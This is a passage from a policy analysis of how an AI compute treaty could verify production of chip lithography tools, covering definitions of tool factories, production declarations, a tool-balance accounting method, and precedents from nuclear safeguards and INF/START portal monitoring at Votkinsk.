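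The narrowest option, the integration rule, would count only the site where a toolmaker puts the main modules together and tests the finished machine. Most of what a treaty would need to count passes through such sites, and there are few of them. If each builder had one site, there would be seven for ASML, Nikon, Canon, SMEE, Multibeam, Substrate, and Aishengna with Yuliangsheng, counted as one builder. Some of these companies will have more than one site, and Tom's Hardware reports that Naura, China's largest maker of chip equipment, has begun developing lithography tools. The 1987 INF Treaty on missiles was narrower still, since it named one plant in each country for permanent monitoring. The integration rule's weakness is that a builder can move final assembly and testing somewhere else.

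A module rule would also count any site that makes a major part of the machine, such as the light source, the projection optics or a stage. It would reveal tools that a state assembles in secret, because the rule would cover the site that makes their lenses, but it would also add many sites to the list. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026) names four makers of the 193 nm lasers: Cymer, Gigaphoton and Coherent, which together hold more than 80% of the market, and Beijing RSLaser, whose prototype is generations behind what an immersion scanner needs. Zeiss makes ASML's optics, and VDL, Kyocera and Berliner Glass have all worked on its wafer stages or related parts. These eight companies would more than double the list even at one site each, before counting any Chinese maker of lenses or stages. ASML alone has thousands of suppliers,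 so the final number depends almost entirely on how the rule defines "major".

Existing law shows how awkward that word is. The US list includes components "specially designed" for a controlled machine. BIS's definition of this phrase excludes fasteners, general-purpose parts, and many parts that work the same way in an uncontrolled product, so a laser equivalent to one in a dry scanner might not be covered. A Dutch list in the Staatsblad (1994), the official journal for statutes, instead used the test of whether a component was the principal element of the goods, judged by quantity, value and technological know-how. A projection lens would almost certainly meet that test, but a wafer handler probably wouldn't.

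A third option is a completion rule, which would count any site able to turn parts into a working tool, regardless of its name or owner. It would include ordinary tool factories, laboratories, rebuilding workshops and idle production lines. The number of extra sites is uncertain because nobody publishes a list of such workshops. Taken literally, the rule would also cover every fab that buys a scanner, since engineers reassemble the machine there, so it would need an exception for reinstalling a tool already in the registry.

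### Hard cases

| Case | Integration rule | Module rule | Completion rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool first completed inside a fab | Misses it if only the toolmaker's own plants count | Covers the module makers | Covers the fab |
| Laboratory building one prototype | Depends on whether it counts as a factory | Covers its suppliers | Covers it once the main parts are together |
| Workshop for imported scanners | Misses it | Misses it if it uses old parts | Covers rebuilding but not repair |
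| Plant that also makes packaging or display tools | Covers it | Covers it, plus suppliers of unrelated products | Covers it |
| Small maker of imprint or electron-beam tools | Covers it | Needs a separate list of modules | Covers it |
| Work split between addresses | Covers one site, or arguably none | Covers only sites that make modules | Covers the site where the tool first works |

A toolmaker could skip the usual factory test, send the lens, the stages and the light source separately to a fab, and have its engineers assemble the machine there for the first time. This would be slower and would probably produce a worse machine, but a government trying to hide a few scanners might accept that. Under the completion rule, the fab becomes a tool factory and the state must declare it. But this obligation does not help inspectors find a secret fab. Only the module rule would give them a separate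 way to do so, starting from the lens maker.

The treaty would also have to say when a tool is complete. SMIC began testing a Chinese immersion scanner in September 2025, and the plan was to bring it into the production line from 2027, after qualification. If "complete" meant ready for commercial production, that machine could print wafers for over a year without appearing in any declaration. Aishengna's first five machines, which DIGITIMES describes as in validation at fabs, raise the same problem. The first exposure of a test wafer is a better threshold. The treaty should specify that this exposure counts even if the wafer was coated with photoresist elsewhere. A scanner in a fab works with a track, a separate machine that coats and develops the wafers, and a builder could otherwise argue that a scanner without a track was unfinished.

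A set of modules that leaves the factory before exposing a wafer should also count as a tool. According to BIS, US export rules treat several containers as a single shipment only if they travel at the same time on the same carrier, from one exporter to one consignee. A factory could evade a definition like that by shipping the crates over a few weeks. Counting projection lenses is simpler, because each scanner needs exactly one (or one set of mirrors, for EUV).

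The Shenzhen laboratory with China's EUV prototype is a borderline case for any definition. A rule based on the first exposure would leave it out until the machine printed a wafer. The American end-use rule avoids this by covering development as well as production. A treaty that did the same would also cover much academic research, including Tsinghua University's idea for an EUV source based on a particle accelerator, which exists mainly on paper. The completion rule can separate the Shenzhen laboratory from such research by covering only sites where a light source, projection optics and a wafer stage are together for assembly into a covered tool. A laboratory that works only on light sources would not have to be declared, but the Shenzhen laboratory would once it had all three, even if it never built a second machine.

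Workshops that deal in imported scanners are harder to classify, because the tools left their original factories years ago. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese fabs have used outside engineers and grey-market parts to modify older ASML machines, and Fedasiuk and Torres say that machines China imported legally were later upgraded to make more advanced chips. The Dutch list of 1994 defined "goods" as both new and used goods, and a treaty would need similar wording. But most of this work modifies existing tools rather than adding new ones. If the treaty covers all immersion scanners regardless of overlay, an upgraded scanner would already be in the registry and need only a corrected entry. The American and Dutch limit on upgrades, a gain of about 1% in wafers per hour, would be far too low here, since ordinary service teams could then count as tool factories.

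Rebuilding is different because it can add a tool. A workshop might combine the lens from one scrapped scanner with the stages from another to make a machine that the registry lists as destroyed or does not list at all. That workshop should count as a tool factory. Some repair firms may also become manufacturers. ChinaTechNews' *Hefei Kaiyue Deploys Flagship 12-Inch Coater-Developer to Advance Lithography Self-Reliance* (2026) describes a company that began with equipment maintenance and now builds tracks that can work with immersion scanners. Tracks are easier to build than scanners, so this is only a rough parallel, but it suggests that states should update their lists of workshops every year.

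SMEE builds lithography tools for printing circuits and for packaging, where they print the much coarser wiring that connects finished chips. Nikon and Canon make tools for display panels. All three definitions cover a plant that makes both covered and uncovered tools, but it is hard to decide how much of the plant to declare. If the state declared only the hall for immersion scanners, the plant could ship a scanner from the next hall by passing it off as a packaging tool. Declaring the whole site closes that gap but exposes a lot of unrelated business. Chinese suppliers had only 18% of their domestic lithography market in 2025, and Tom's Hardware says most of that was older types and packaging tools. Inspectors at a plant like SMEE's would therefore spend much of their time confirming that machines were not covered.

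### Imprint and electron-beam tools

The module rule works poorly for machines that are not scanners. An imprint tool's critical parts are the template and the mechanism that aligns it, while an electron-beam tool's are the columns that generate and steer the beams. Each new method would need its own list of major modules, and the list would always lag behind the technology. The completion rule would not need updating, because it applies to any site that can produce a working tool.

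The treaty does need a suitable limit on which electron-beam tools count. The American limit of a 15 nm beam would include writers that university laboratories use to make single devices, so every company that supplies them would count as a tool factory. The export list sets no minimum speed for these tools, but a treaty could add one, because a slow tool matters much less. An electron-beam tool that handles one wafer an hour, works 60% of the time, and writes only the dozen most critical layers, once each, can serve 438 wafers a year. With the earlier assumptions of 60 dies per wafer and a 40% yield, that is about 10,500 working dies, or 3,200 H100-equivalents, compared with 95,000 for the illustrative scanner.

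A threshold of about one wafer an hour would exclude most lithography writers used for research, which are far slower, and still include a production tool such as the one Multibeam is trying to build. The threshold should apply to the combined output of a group of tools as well as to single tools, since thirty slow machines in one building could match a scanner.

It would be a mistake to count only factories that make a minimum number of tools per year. Tom's Hardware reports that Nikon sold 11 immersion scanners in its 2024 fiscal year and none in the first three quarters of the next. A threshold of ten would have included Nikon one year and perhaps not the next, and Aishengna's planned five for 2026 would fall below it. Makers with small output could have fewer inspections, but they should still be on the list.

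### A definition that covers most of the cases

Companies can also divide the work between addresses. Potkin (2026) used corporate and recruitment records to trace Aishengna and Yuliangsheng to a shared address, but that address does not show where either company assembles anything. Kaiyue has facilities in four cities for a simpler product. If a toolmaker designs a scanner in one place, assembles it in a second and tests it in a third, it could argue under the integration rule that neither the assembly site nor the test site is the site of final integration. The treaty can prevent this by treating every site that handles the machine between the mounting of its optics and its first exposure as part of one factory. The design office would not count, because no machine passes through it.

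With these changes, the completion rule handles the cases best. A treaty might define a tool factory as any site where a person first brings a covered lithography tool into working order, rebuilds one from parts, or keeps together the main parts and test equipment needed to do either. Sites that share this work would count as one factory. A site that only repairs or reinstalls a tool already in the registry would not count.

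The drawback is that the boundary is vaguer than under the integration rule. Any large fab has spare parts, measuring instruments and engineers who can realign a scanner, so a suspicious government could call almost any fab a tool factory. A spare projection lens would be a useful warning sign, since a fab that only maintains its scanners has little reason to keep one. But this sign applies only to scanners, and inspectors would still have to argue about laboratories and workshops case by case. States would also have to reveal prototypes long before they had a product to sell.

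Even this definition would not lead inspectors to a site that a state leaves off its list. To find such a site, they would need some information from the makers of lenses and light sources. The treaty could require those companies to report what they ship without classing them as tool factories, much as nuclear inspection rules require states to declare certain kinds of component manufacturing. For the Chinese scanners, the most important reports would be those from lens makers and any second-hand dealers in Zeiss optics.

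## Declaring production

Once a treaty has defined a tool factory, each state has to report what its factories make. This declaration would serve roughly the same purpose for home-built tools as vendors' sales files do for imported ones. Inspectors can check much of it by counting, but counting at declared sites won't find a tool that the state has left out of all its reports.

### What a state would report

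No published AI treaty proposal sets out such a declaration, so the version in the table borrows from two nuclear agreements. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), usually called the Additional Protocol, is a standard text under which states tell the agency about their nuclear-related industry as well as their nuclear material. New START, signed in 2010, limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia and required each to notify the other about individual missiles.

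| Information | Baseline (once) | Regular report | Notice of a single event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites and owners | Every tool factory, with its owner, address and a site map | Yearly changes | – |
| Product types | Every covered type | Yearly changes | First prototype of a new type |
| Capacity | Tools per year, and number of test bays | Yearly | – |
| Output | Every covered tool built so far, by serial number | Quarterly | – |
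| Destinations | Where each of those tools is now | Quarterly confirmation of arrivals | Before each tool leaves the factory |
| Stock | Finished and unfinished tools, spare lenses and light sources | Quarterly | – |
| Scrapped tools | All so far, and what happened to the main parts | Quarterly | Before dismantling starts |
| Planned expansion | Construction under way | Yearly, for the next few years | – |

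The baseline has to list every covered tool each factory has made, because tools built before the treaty would otherwise never appear in any report. For Chinese immersion scanners, that would be only about 25 machines by the end of 2027 if production goes to plan. The baseline should also include projection lenses in storage, since a state with ten spare lenses is much closer to building ten more scanners than a state with none.

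Under the Additional Protocol, most of the baseline is due within 180 days of the agreement's entry into force. With the same deadline in an AI treaty, a factory making 20 lithography tools a year could ship about ten before the baseline was due, so notices of shipments should start on the treaty's first day.

The Protocol's yearly updates would be slow too. They are due by May 15 and cover the previous calendar year, so inspectors might not hear of a change made in January until 16 months later. States report exports of listed nuclear equipment quarterly, within 60 days after the end of each quarter. A tool treaty could use the yearly schedule for sites and capacity, which change slowly, and the quarterly one for output. It should also copy the Protocol's rule that a state with nothing new to report in its yearly update must say so.

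For single shipments, New START is the better model. Its notification formats, which the US Department of Defense has published, include a form for solid-fuelled missiles leaving a production plant. The form has fields for the type, the number of missiles, their unique identifiers, the plant and the date of exit, but none for the destination. The United States and Russia reported a missile's new location on a separate form for changes in data, along with the new total at that location. A notice that a lithography tool has left its factory should include the destination, so that inspectors know which fab to check.

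The 1991 START treaty, New START's predecessor, let the parties report many changes up to five days after they happened, but required 30 days' warning before covered items left a newly built facility. A week or two of warning would probably be enough for a scanner, because scanners take a long time to install. The paperwork would be light even for ASML, which sold 179 EUV and immersion machines in 2025, or about one every two days.

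Each tool also needs a unique number. Under START, the inspected side used its own technology to mark each mobile missile with a non-repeating production number, according to the treaty annex published by the U.S. Department of State. Lithography tools already have serial numbers, so a similar rule would cost almost nothing. However, a dishonest builder could put the same number on two tools. Inspectors would catch this only if they checked both tools at about the same time or recorded other features of each tool.

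A scanner is shipped in many crates, so the treaty has to specify which part counts as the scanner. For missiles stored and moved in stages, New START counted the first stage as the missile. The AI treaty could count the projection lens as the scanner, and the registry should then list the lens's number beside the number on the frame.

### The tool balance

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. The Additional Protocol uses the two words together, and an IAEA brochure describes the agency's aim as credible assurance about undeclared activities as well as declared material. Inspectors can test whether a declaration is correct by starting from what it lists, but to test whether it is complete they need some information from another source.

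The main test of correctness is the tool balance:

Tools produced = installed + in transit + in stock + exported + scrapped

This version counts from the factory's first tool. If the count starts later, tools already in transit or in stock are also added to the left-hand side.

Suppose a factory declares that it made 25 tools over two years. Inspectors find 21 in fabs, 2 in transit and 1 in the factory's stock. None were exported, and the inspectors confirm that 1 was scrapped. The sum is 21 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 25, so the difference from the declared total is zero. The table compares this result with four others.

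| What happened | Tools really made | Declared | Accounted for | Difference | Serial numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is as declared | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | All match |
| One declared tool is missing | 25 | 25 | 24 | +1 | One has no tool |
| A declared fab has an extra tool | 26 | 25 | 26 | −1 | One tool is not on the list |
| One tool is missing and another is extra | 26 | 25 | 25 | 0 | Two mismatches |
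| One tool is in no declaration at all | 26 | 25 | 25 | 0 | All match |

A declared tool may be missing because a fab took it apart for spares, or moved it to another site before anyone updated the registry. It might also be printing AI chips in an undeclared fab. Inspectors can use the serial number to identify the missing machine, then question the buyer, the haulier and the engineers who were supposed to install it.

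An extra tool is more worrying, because it means the production records are incomplete. Someone built the machine without declaring it, rebuilt it from old parts, or imported it without reporting it. Any of these could have happened more than once. The lens and laser may help show which happened, since each has its own maker and serial number.

Inspectors can be stricter with these differences than with nuclear material. A plant that handles uranium has to measure it, and measurements are never exact, so small gaps in the accounts are normal. Scanners can be counted exactly, so if the declarations are honest, the difference should be zero once late paperwork has arrived. Even a difference of one is worth pursuing, given how many AI chips a single scanner could help to make.

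Inspectors have to match serial numbers as well as count machines, because totals alone would miss the fourth case in the table. If a state sent a declared scanner to a secret fab and put an undeclared one in its place, the count would still be 25.

The four tools outside the fabs also need close attention, although they are few. A state could list a hidden scanner as "in transit" for years, so the treaty should set a time limit after which inspectors treat a tool that has not arrived as missing. For scrapped tools, New START's forms are again useful because they provide for separate notices when a party intends to eliminate a weapon, when it begins and when it finishes. Inspectors would want to see a scrapped tool's projection lens destroyed so that nobody can reuse it.

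Inspectors cannot detect the last case in the table from the balance. The factory makes a 26th scanner, leaves it out of its production figures and ships it to a fab that the state has not declared either. The true balance is 26 = 22 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 1. The declared balance omits the machine from both sides, so it still adds up, at 25 = 21 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 1. It would also add up if the state hid ten machines this way, and the accounts would look the same as those of an honest state.

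The balance still makes cheating harder. The state can't put the undeclared scanner in a fab that inspectors visit, because they would notice the extra tool. It therefore has to equip a separate fab and hide the whole site.

### Looking for undeclared tools

Inspectors can use the factory's capacity to estimate roughly how many tools could be missing from its declaration. If it has six test bays and each scanner spends four months in one, it could finish 18 scanners a year, or 36 in two years. If it declared 25 for those two years, it could have built up to 11 more. This gap is weak evidence of cheating, since Chinese toolmakers have honest reasons to run below capacity, above all late parts. Its main use is to show inspectors how many undeclared scanners they would need to rule out.

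Purchases of components are probably the best evidence of how many tools a factory has built. Suppose a lens maker reports that it sent 29 projection lenses to the factory. Inspectors find 25 in declared tools and 2 on the shelf as spares, and the lens maker took 1 back as defective. One lens is missing, so the factory may have built a scanner it didn't declare. This comparison works only if the lens maker's records are accurate. A German company has little reason to hide sales for the Chinese government, but a Chinese lens maker that answers to the same government as the toolmaker could leave the same lens out of its records. That would move the discrepancy one step up the supply chain, to the lens maker's own purchases, and make it harder to hide, because more companies would have to keep matching false records.

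Staff records could reveal installations. If 21 scanners went into fabs, the toolmaker's payroll and travel records should show about 21 installation jobs. A team that spent weeks at an address with no registered tool would be a strong lead. But the company holds these records, and a government willing to hide a scanner would presumably be willing to alter them. Interviews are harder to falsify, provided the engineers can speak without being punished.

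Buildings are easier to find in satellite images than tools are. A state could use national technical means (its own satellites and other remote sensors) to spot a new hall at a tool factory and check it against the declared expansion plans. It might also notice a large new industrial building with an unusually strong power supply. It could not count the scanners inside a building, and the trucks that carry the crated scanners look like any other trucks.

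Scher and colleagues suggest looking for hidden AI chips by combining supply-chain tracking, open-source research, monitoring of power consumption and whistleblowers with the work of intelligence agencies. The same methods would suit the search for hidden scanners. Open-source research has already revealed the link between Aishengna and Yuliangsheng. Tips from intelligence agencies have the best record in the nuclear field, but they are the least dependable for routine use, because an agency may withhold a tip to protect its source, and other states may suspect it of inventing the tip.

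When these methods raise a suspicion, inspectors have to visit the site. The Additional Protocol would be a poor model for these challenge inspections. It lets the agency name any location in a country, but at a site with no other connection to the declaration, inspectors may at first only collect environmental samples, and may look around only if the samples don't settle the matter. This makes sense for uranium, which leaves traces that a laboratory can identify. But a secret AI fab would leave much the same chemicals as an ordinary chip factory, so inspectors of lithography tools would need the right to enter the cleanroom.

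The Protocol's usual notice of at least 24 hours would be less of a problem. A state could shred documents in that time, but it would struggle to dismantle and crate an immersion scanner and disguise the cleanroom.

Hiding many tools is riskier than hiding one. If inspectors had a 20% chance of finding each undeclared scanner, and the chances were independent, they would find at least one out of five about 67% of the time. But the chances are linked, because the state would probably put all five in the same fab. Baker reports that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, unlike the weaker systems before them. This is encouraging, although some failures may have gone unnoticed.

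### What states have agreed to declare

The closest precedent for declaring tool factories is a list of 15 activities in an annex to the Additional Protocol. The first is the manufacture of centrifuge rotor tubes or the assembly of gas centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Centrifuge plants and scanner factories pose a similar problem because both make equipment that a state would need for a forbidden product. For each location that carries out a listed activity, the state must give "a description of the scale of operations". The agency's board can amend the list, and changes take effect four months later, which is useful in a treaty on fast-moving technology.

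"Scale of operations" is vague because the negotiators could not agree on anything more exact. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) traces the phrase through the drafts. In 1992 the agency's staff proposed that states report their stocks and domestic production of sensitive equipment. Russia supported the idea, but Canada, Japan and the United States objected, and the staff dropped it within months. It came back in 1996, in drafts that included reporting of each site's current annual production and production capacity.

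Brazil replied that these figures were sensitive and that a state should be able to withhold them. Belgium accepted declaring capacity but thought firms would be reluctant to release actual output. By January 1997 the United States had changed sides and argued that a gross disparity between a state's capacity and its production might point to undeclared activities. Germany answered that order-of-magnitude estimates were enough for that purpose. The chairman then replaced both figures with the phrase in the final text.

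Germany's point was reasonable for centrifuges, which an enrichment plant uses by the thousand, but it would not hold for scanners. Inspectors could not calculate a balance from a report that a factory had made "between 10 and 100" tools. A lithography treaty would therefore need the exact numbers that states refused to write into the Protocol, as well as serial numbers. ASML, the largest toolmaker, already publishes its sales by type, so its totals are hardly secret, though it does not disclose where each machine goes.

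Inspectors' access to the listed manufacturers is also limited. Under the IAEA's text, the agency must not check the information "mechanistically or systematically". Inspectors may visit a centrifuge workshop only to resolve a question or an inconsistency, and only after the state has had a chance to explain. There they can look around and examine production and shipping records. If the state cannot let them in, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them by other means. Iran for a time accepted closer monitoring of its workshops. A tool balance needs a routine count, which would go well beyond these rules.

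Even this modest precedent applies unevenly across states. *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* (Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues, 2009) reports that 86 states without nuclear weapons had adopted the full Model Additional Protocol. They include the Netherlands, where ASML is based, and Germany, where Zeiss is based. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states had no obligation to accept any of it, and each wrote its own version.

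China signed its protocol on December 31, 1998, and it entered into force on March 28, 2002, according to the IAEA's list of China's agreements. China was the first of the five to have one in force, but its version is among the narrowest. As Uribe and colleagues explain, it covers only activities that China carries out for, or together with, a state without nuclear weapons. China does not have to declare a factory that assembles centrifuges purely for Chinese plants. China also removed the descriptions of buildings on nuclear sites, the agency's right to ask it to confirm imports, and every article on inspectors' access. As a result, according to a summary from NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, inspectors get no physical access to any facility under this protocol.

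If an AI treaty copied China's version, Aishengna would have to declare only the scanners it made for foreign customers, and it has no known foreign customers. The scanners it made for domestic customers, which are the reason for having a declaration, would all be exempt.

Other nuclear powers kept exemptions too. Russia also refused access. The UK government (2024) text requires a declaration of listed manufacturing only if it is linked to fuel-cycle operations in a state without nuclear weapons. The United States adopted the whole model but added an exclusion for activities of direct national security significance. Uribe and colleagues note that it can invoke this exclusion without giving a reason. An American government that regards advanced chips as a security matter might want the same clause in an AI treaty.

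Under New START, two rivals went further and told each other about individual weapons by number. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* says the treaty entered into force on February 5, 2011, and was extended for five years in February 2021, so it expired in February 2026, but it had broken down before then. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* records that the United States found Russia in breach on January 31, 2023, for allegedly refusing inspections, and that President Putin announced a suspension three weeks later. Powerful states can evidently accept detailed production notices, but they can also stop honouring the treaty that requires them. If a toolmaking state abruptly stopped sending notices, that would at least warn the others to look more closely.

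A purely voluntary system is unlikely to be enough. The UN General Assembly set up the Register of Conventional Arms in 1991 and asks states to report their imports and exports of major weapons to it each year. It also invites them to report what their armed forces bought from national production, which resembles a declaration of home-built tools. More than 100 states reported each year in the early 2000s. Far fewer have in recent years, and most of those leave out national production.

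China has a better record under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds every party to declare certain chemical plants and open them to inspectors. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that the country has filed its initial and annual declarations on time and had received more than 726 inspections by July 2025. The total does not separate chemical factories from other sites, such as those holding weapons that Japan abandoned in China. On nuclear weapons, however, the ministry argues in *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) that transparency should be voluntary and depend on each country's circumstances. A Chinese declaration of scanners might follow either precedent, depending on whether Beijing sees its toolmakers as ordinary industry or as part of its national security.

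## Continuous monitoring of what leaves the factory

The tool balance cannot reveal a scanner that a factory builds but omits from every report, but inspectors watching the factory's gates might see it leave. The United States and the Soviet Union began this kind of portal monitoring at each other's missile plants in 1988, and American inspectors stayed at one Russian plant until 2009. The method would need changes at a scanner factory, because a scanner ships in many crates rather than in one piece as a missile does.

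### Two missile plants

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range, including the production of new ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter from a history of the treaty's inspections, explains that each side could check the production ban by keeping up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. The Americans went to the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, in a closed city about 1,000 kilometres northeast of Moscow. The Soviets went to a plant at Magna, Utah, owned by the company Hercules. Both teams arrived on July 2, 1988. According to the National Academies Press' *A Status Report on INF Inspections*, it was mainly the Americans who had insisted on this portal monitoring.

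Votkinsk was the harder plant to monitor. It had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. One measurable difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25, so inspectors had to detect a difference of 20 centimetres inside a closed canister.

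Magna posed no such problem, because Hercules had stopped making rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile there in June 1987. The United States opened the plant to inspectors for the sake of reciprocity. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes it as the only American defence plant that Soviet personnel ever inspected continuously.

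### From the fence to the canister

The inspectors could not enter either plant, so they relied on monitoring the boundary. At Magna, a new double chain-link fence, nine feet high and two miles long, enclosed 185 acres. At Votkinsk, the perimeter was 4.7 kilometres long. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* places the American compound 50 yards from the main exit, beside the railway line and the road. Inspectors patrolled both perimeters, and the Americans always worked in pairs.

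The treaty's inspection protocol, available from the Federation of American Scientists, required anything large enough to hold a banned missile or its longest stage to leave through a single gate, the portal. A site could have at most two other exits, which the inspecting side could fit with sensors. Aircraft could not land inside the perimeter except in an emergency.

Before a large shipment reached the portal, the host had to declare whether it contained a missile or missile stage at least as big as a banned one. The inspectors could then weigh and measure the vehicle. If it was too small or too light to hold a banned missile or its longest stage, it left without further inspection. At Magna, the limits were 3.68 metres in length and 1.02 metres in diameter, the size of the Pershing II's first stage. The Federation of American Scientists describes how Soviet inspectors checked cargo against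 these limits with a measuring tape and a fixed rod. The two governments later reduced the length limit to 3.25 metres. The size rule saved the inspectors a lot of work, because 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left the Magna site every week.

If the host declared that a large vehicle held no missile, the inspectors could look inside. If they found a container or covered object big enough to hide a missile, the host had to show that it didn't hide one. The inspectors could therefore rule out a missile without learning what the cargo was.

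Inspectors looked most closely at vehicles that the host declared to be carrying a missile. They could weigh and measure the canister and use an imaging machine to examine the missile inside. Eight times a year, they could pick a canister and have it opened, although the missile had to stay in it. After each month, the team leader gave the host a written report on how many declared missiles had left and what the inspectors had measured.

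### Staff and costs

A permanent watch needs many more people than are on duty at any moment. In the first weeks at Votkinsk, each shift had a duty officer and three inspectors, but the full team had up to 30 people. Up to 23 of them worked for a contractor, Hughes Technical Services. The contractor's staff included engineers, linguists, physician assistants and chefs. In an account reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, a nurse who joined the team in 1991 wrote that everyone also took 12-hour shifts at the gate several times a week.

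Published costs are incomplete. The Federation of American Scientists puts the Hughes contract at $1.8 million. Housing for the Soviet inspectors in Utah cost $1.6 million, about $53,000 per person, and the treaty required the inspecting side to pay. The US Air Force also flew ten planeloads of furnishings and equipment to the city nearest Votkinsk in January 1989. Even with inflation and years of salaries added, the total cost would probably be modest for a treaty on machines this expensive.

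American officials came to think some of the equipment was excessive. After the first year, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the United States had sometimes engaged in technological "overkill" and that complex instruments had caused delays. The officials thought the equipment might still be needed for a later treaty on long-range missiles.

### The dispute over the X-ray machine

CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough for a railcar, caused more trouble than any other instrument. It was meant to measure the second stage inside the canister, and the US government did not consider the monitoring fully operational without it. Soviet negotiators had proposed imaging devices during the treaty talks. But the Federation of American Scientists recounts that Soviet officials still had to approve the machine's technical documents, the equipment and the operating procedures, and Soviet engineers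 had to finish the building that would house it. American experts declared it ready in January 1990, 18 months after the inspectors had arrived.

In late February, Soviet officials raised concerns about X-ray safety, the storage of magnetic tapes and joint operating procedures. On March 1, a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant and the American commander asked to scan it. The Soviets would not move it into the machine. Both sides agreed to park it in a climate-controlled building in the American compound, where inspectors watched it constantly. On the evening of March 9, plant officials said they were taking it away. The Americans took photographs and asked to see inside the canister, which the Soviets opened. Two more railcars left that day after a manual inspection but without a scan, over American objections.

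The US Secretary of State protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes to the procedures. The machine was scanning railcars by the end of March. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* describes the episode as a rare low point for the treaty.

The treaty had given the Americans a clear right to image missiles, but the host could delay the imaging until the two sides settled the details of the X-ray machine. A treaty on lithography scanners should therefore name each monitoring instrument and have both sides test it before monitoring starts. It should also include a simple backup. At Votkinsk, the Americans could still examine the first missile without the X-ray machine because they had the right to open a canister.

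### Counting permitted missiles

START used portal monitoring to count missiles that Russia was allowed to make, whereas inspectors under the INF Treaty had looked for a missile that the Soviet Union was not allowed to make. *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility* (Lewis, 2009) explains that counting production gave some confidence that the other side was not preparing to break out of the treaty with mobile missiles, which are designed to be hard to find. Inspectors at a scanner factory would have much the same task, since the tools are legal and become hard to find once they leave the factory.

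The U.S. State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*, an annex to START, required the host to say, at least 30 minutes before a large object reached the portal, whether it was or contained a missile that the treaty counted. If so, the host also had to give the number and type in writing. Monitors could read the unique number on each mobile missile or its canister, and the host had to show them that the contents matched the declaration.

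The host chose how to prove that a vehicle held no missile. It could let the monitors measure the vehicle, weigh it or look inside. For a closed container, it could also offer an image of the contents. Monitors had no general right to X-ray missiles, although they'd had one under the INF Treaty. DTRA's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the US defence agency that ran the Votkinsk site, says they measured and visually inspected each canister instead.

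At plants that made mobile missiles with multiple warheads, START also allowed monitors to check up to five times a year that no first-stage motors with their nozzles attached were leaving separately. This is the closest precedent in the missile treaties for counting a scanner by one of its modules.

Over time, the arrangement became one-sided. START monitoring began in January 1995 at Votkinsk and at Pavlograd in Ukraine, but ended at Pavlograd that May. Russia's right to monitor a missile plant at Promontory, Utah, lapsed in April 2001 because the United States had stopped making missiles there. A month later, the INF monitoring at Magna and Votkinsk reached its 13-year limit. American monitors stayed at Votkinsk under START, but Russia no longer had monitors at any American plant.

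### Why New START dropped it

Russia wanted to end the monitoring at Votkinsk, which its military regarded as intrusive and disadvantageous. *Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations* (Semenov, 2021) reconstructs the 2009 negotiations from leaked American diplomatic cables. The first American draft of New START would have continued the monitoring on a reciprocal basis, but Russia had no interest in watching an American plant in return. Its chief negotiator told the Americans to be under no illusion that Russia would reconsider.

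The United States then offered to give up its resident monitors in exchange for three measures. Each mobile missile would carry a permanent number, Russia would give at least 60 hours' notice before one left the plant, and a camera at the rail exit would send pictures by satellite to an American monitoring facility. The United States would give notices and accept a camera at a similar plant of its own. It also proposed letting Russians stay permanently outside nuclear storage facilities at two American submarine bases. Russia still objected to rules aimed at its mobile missiles. The final treaty required 48 hours' notice and numbers on both countries' missiles and bombers, but it left out the camera.

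American officials also had reasons to give up the monitoring. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 111-6* points out that New START set no separate limit on mobile missiles, so the United States had less need to count them at the factory. The United States would also know from the notices when to point its satellites at the plant. The Congressional Research Service adds that the Soviet Union had made dozens of missiles a year in the 1980s, while Russia was adding fewer than ten, and that 15 years of counting had given the United States much more confidence in its figures.

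The decision was controversial in Washington. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Obama administration officials blamed a deal they had inherited from the Bush administration. Paula DeSutter, a former Bush official, replied that there had been only a proposal. She said it omitted Votkinsk because it limited warheads rather than missiles, and that Obama's negotiators could have added the monitoring back. Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Votkinsk* (2009) expressed disbelief at that suggestion. A Republican Senate aide warned that Russia could now deploy hundreds of missiles, but this was unlikely to happen soon because Russia was producing fewer than ten a year.

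Most of the American reasons for ending continuous monitoring would not apply to Chinese scanners. China's output is rising, and inspectors have never counted it. Shipment notices would also be less useful without monitoring at the factory gate, because a satellite could not pick out the truck carrying a scanner. But China could raise the same objection as Russia, since the United States has no immersion scanner factory to open in return. One solution, suggested by the American offer on submarine bases, is to trade access to different kinds of site.

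The Votkinsk experience also offers the host a reason to accept monitoring. The Senate report says some earlier estimates of Soviet weapons production were too high. Press reports already differ on China's planned output, and a count at the factory gate could protect China from an exaggerated estimate.

### Choosing what to count

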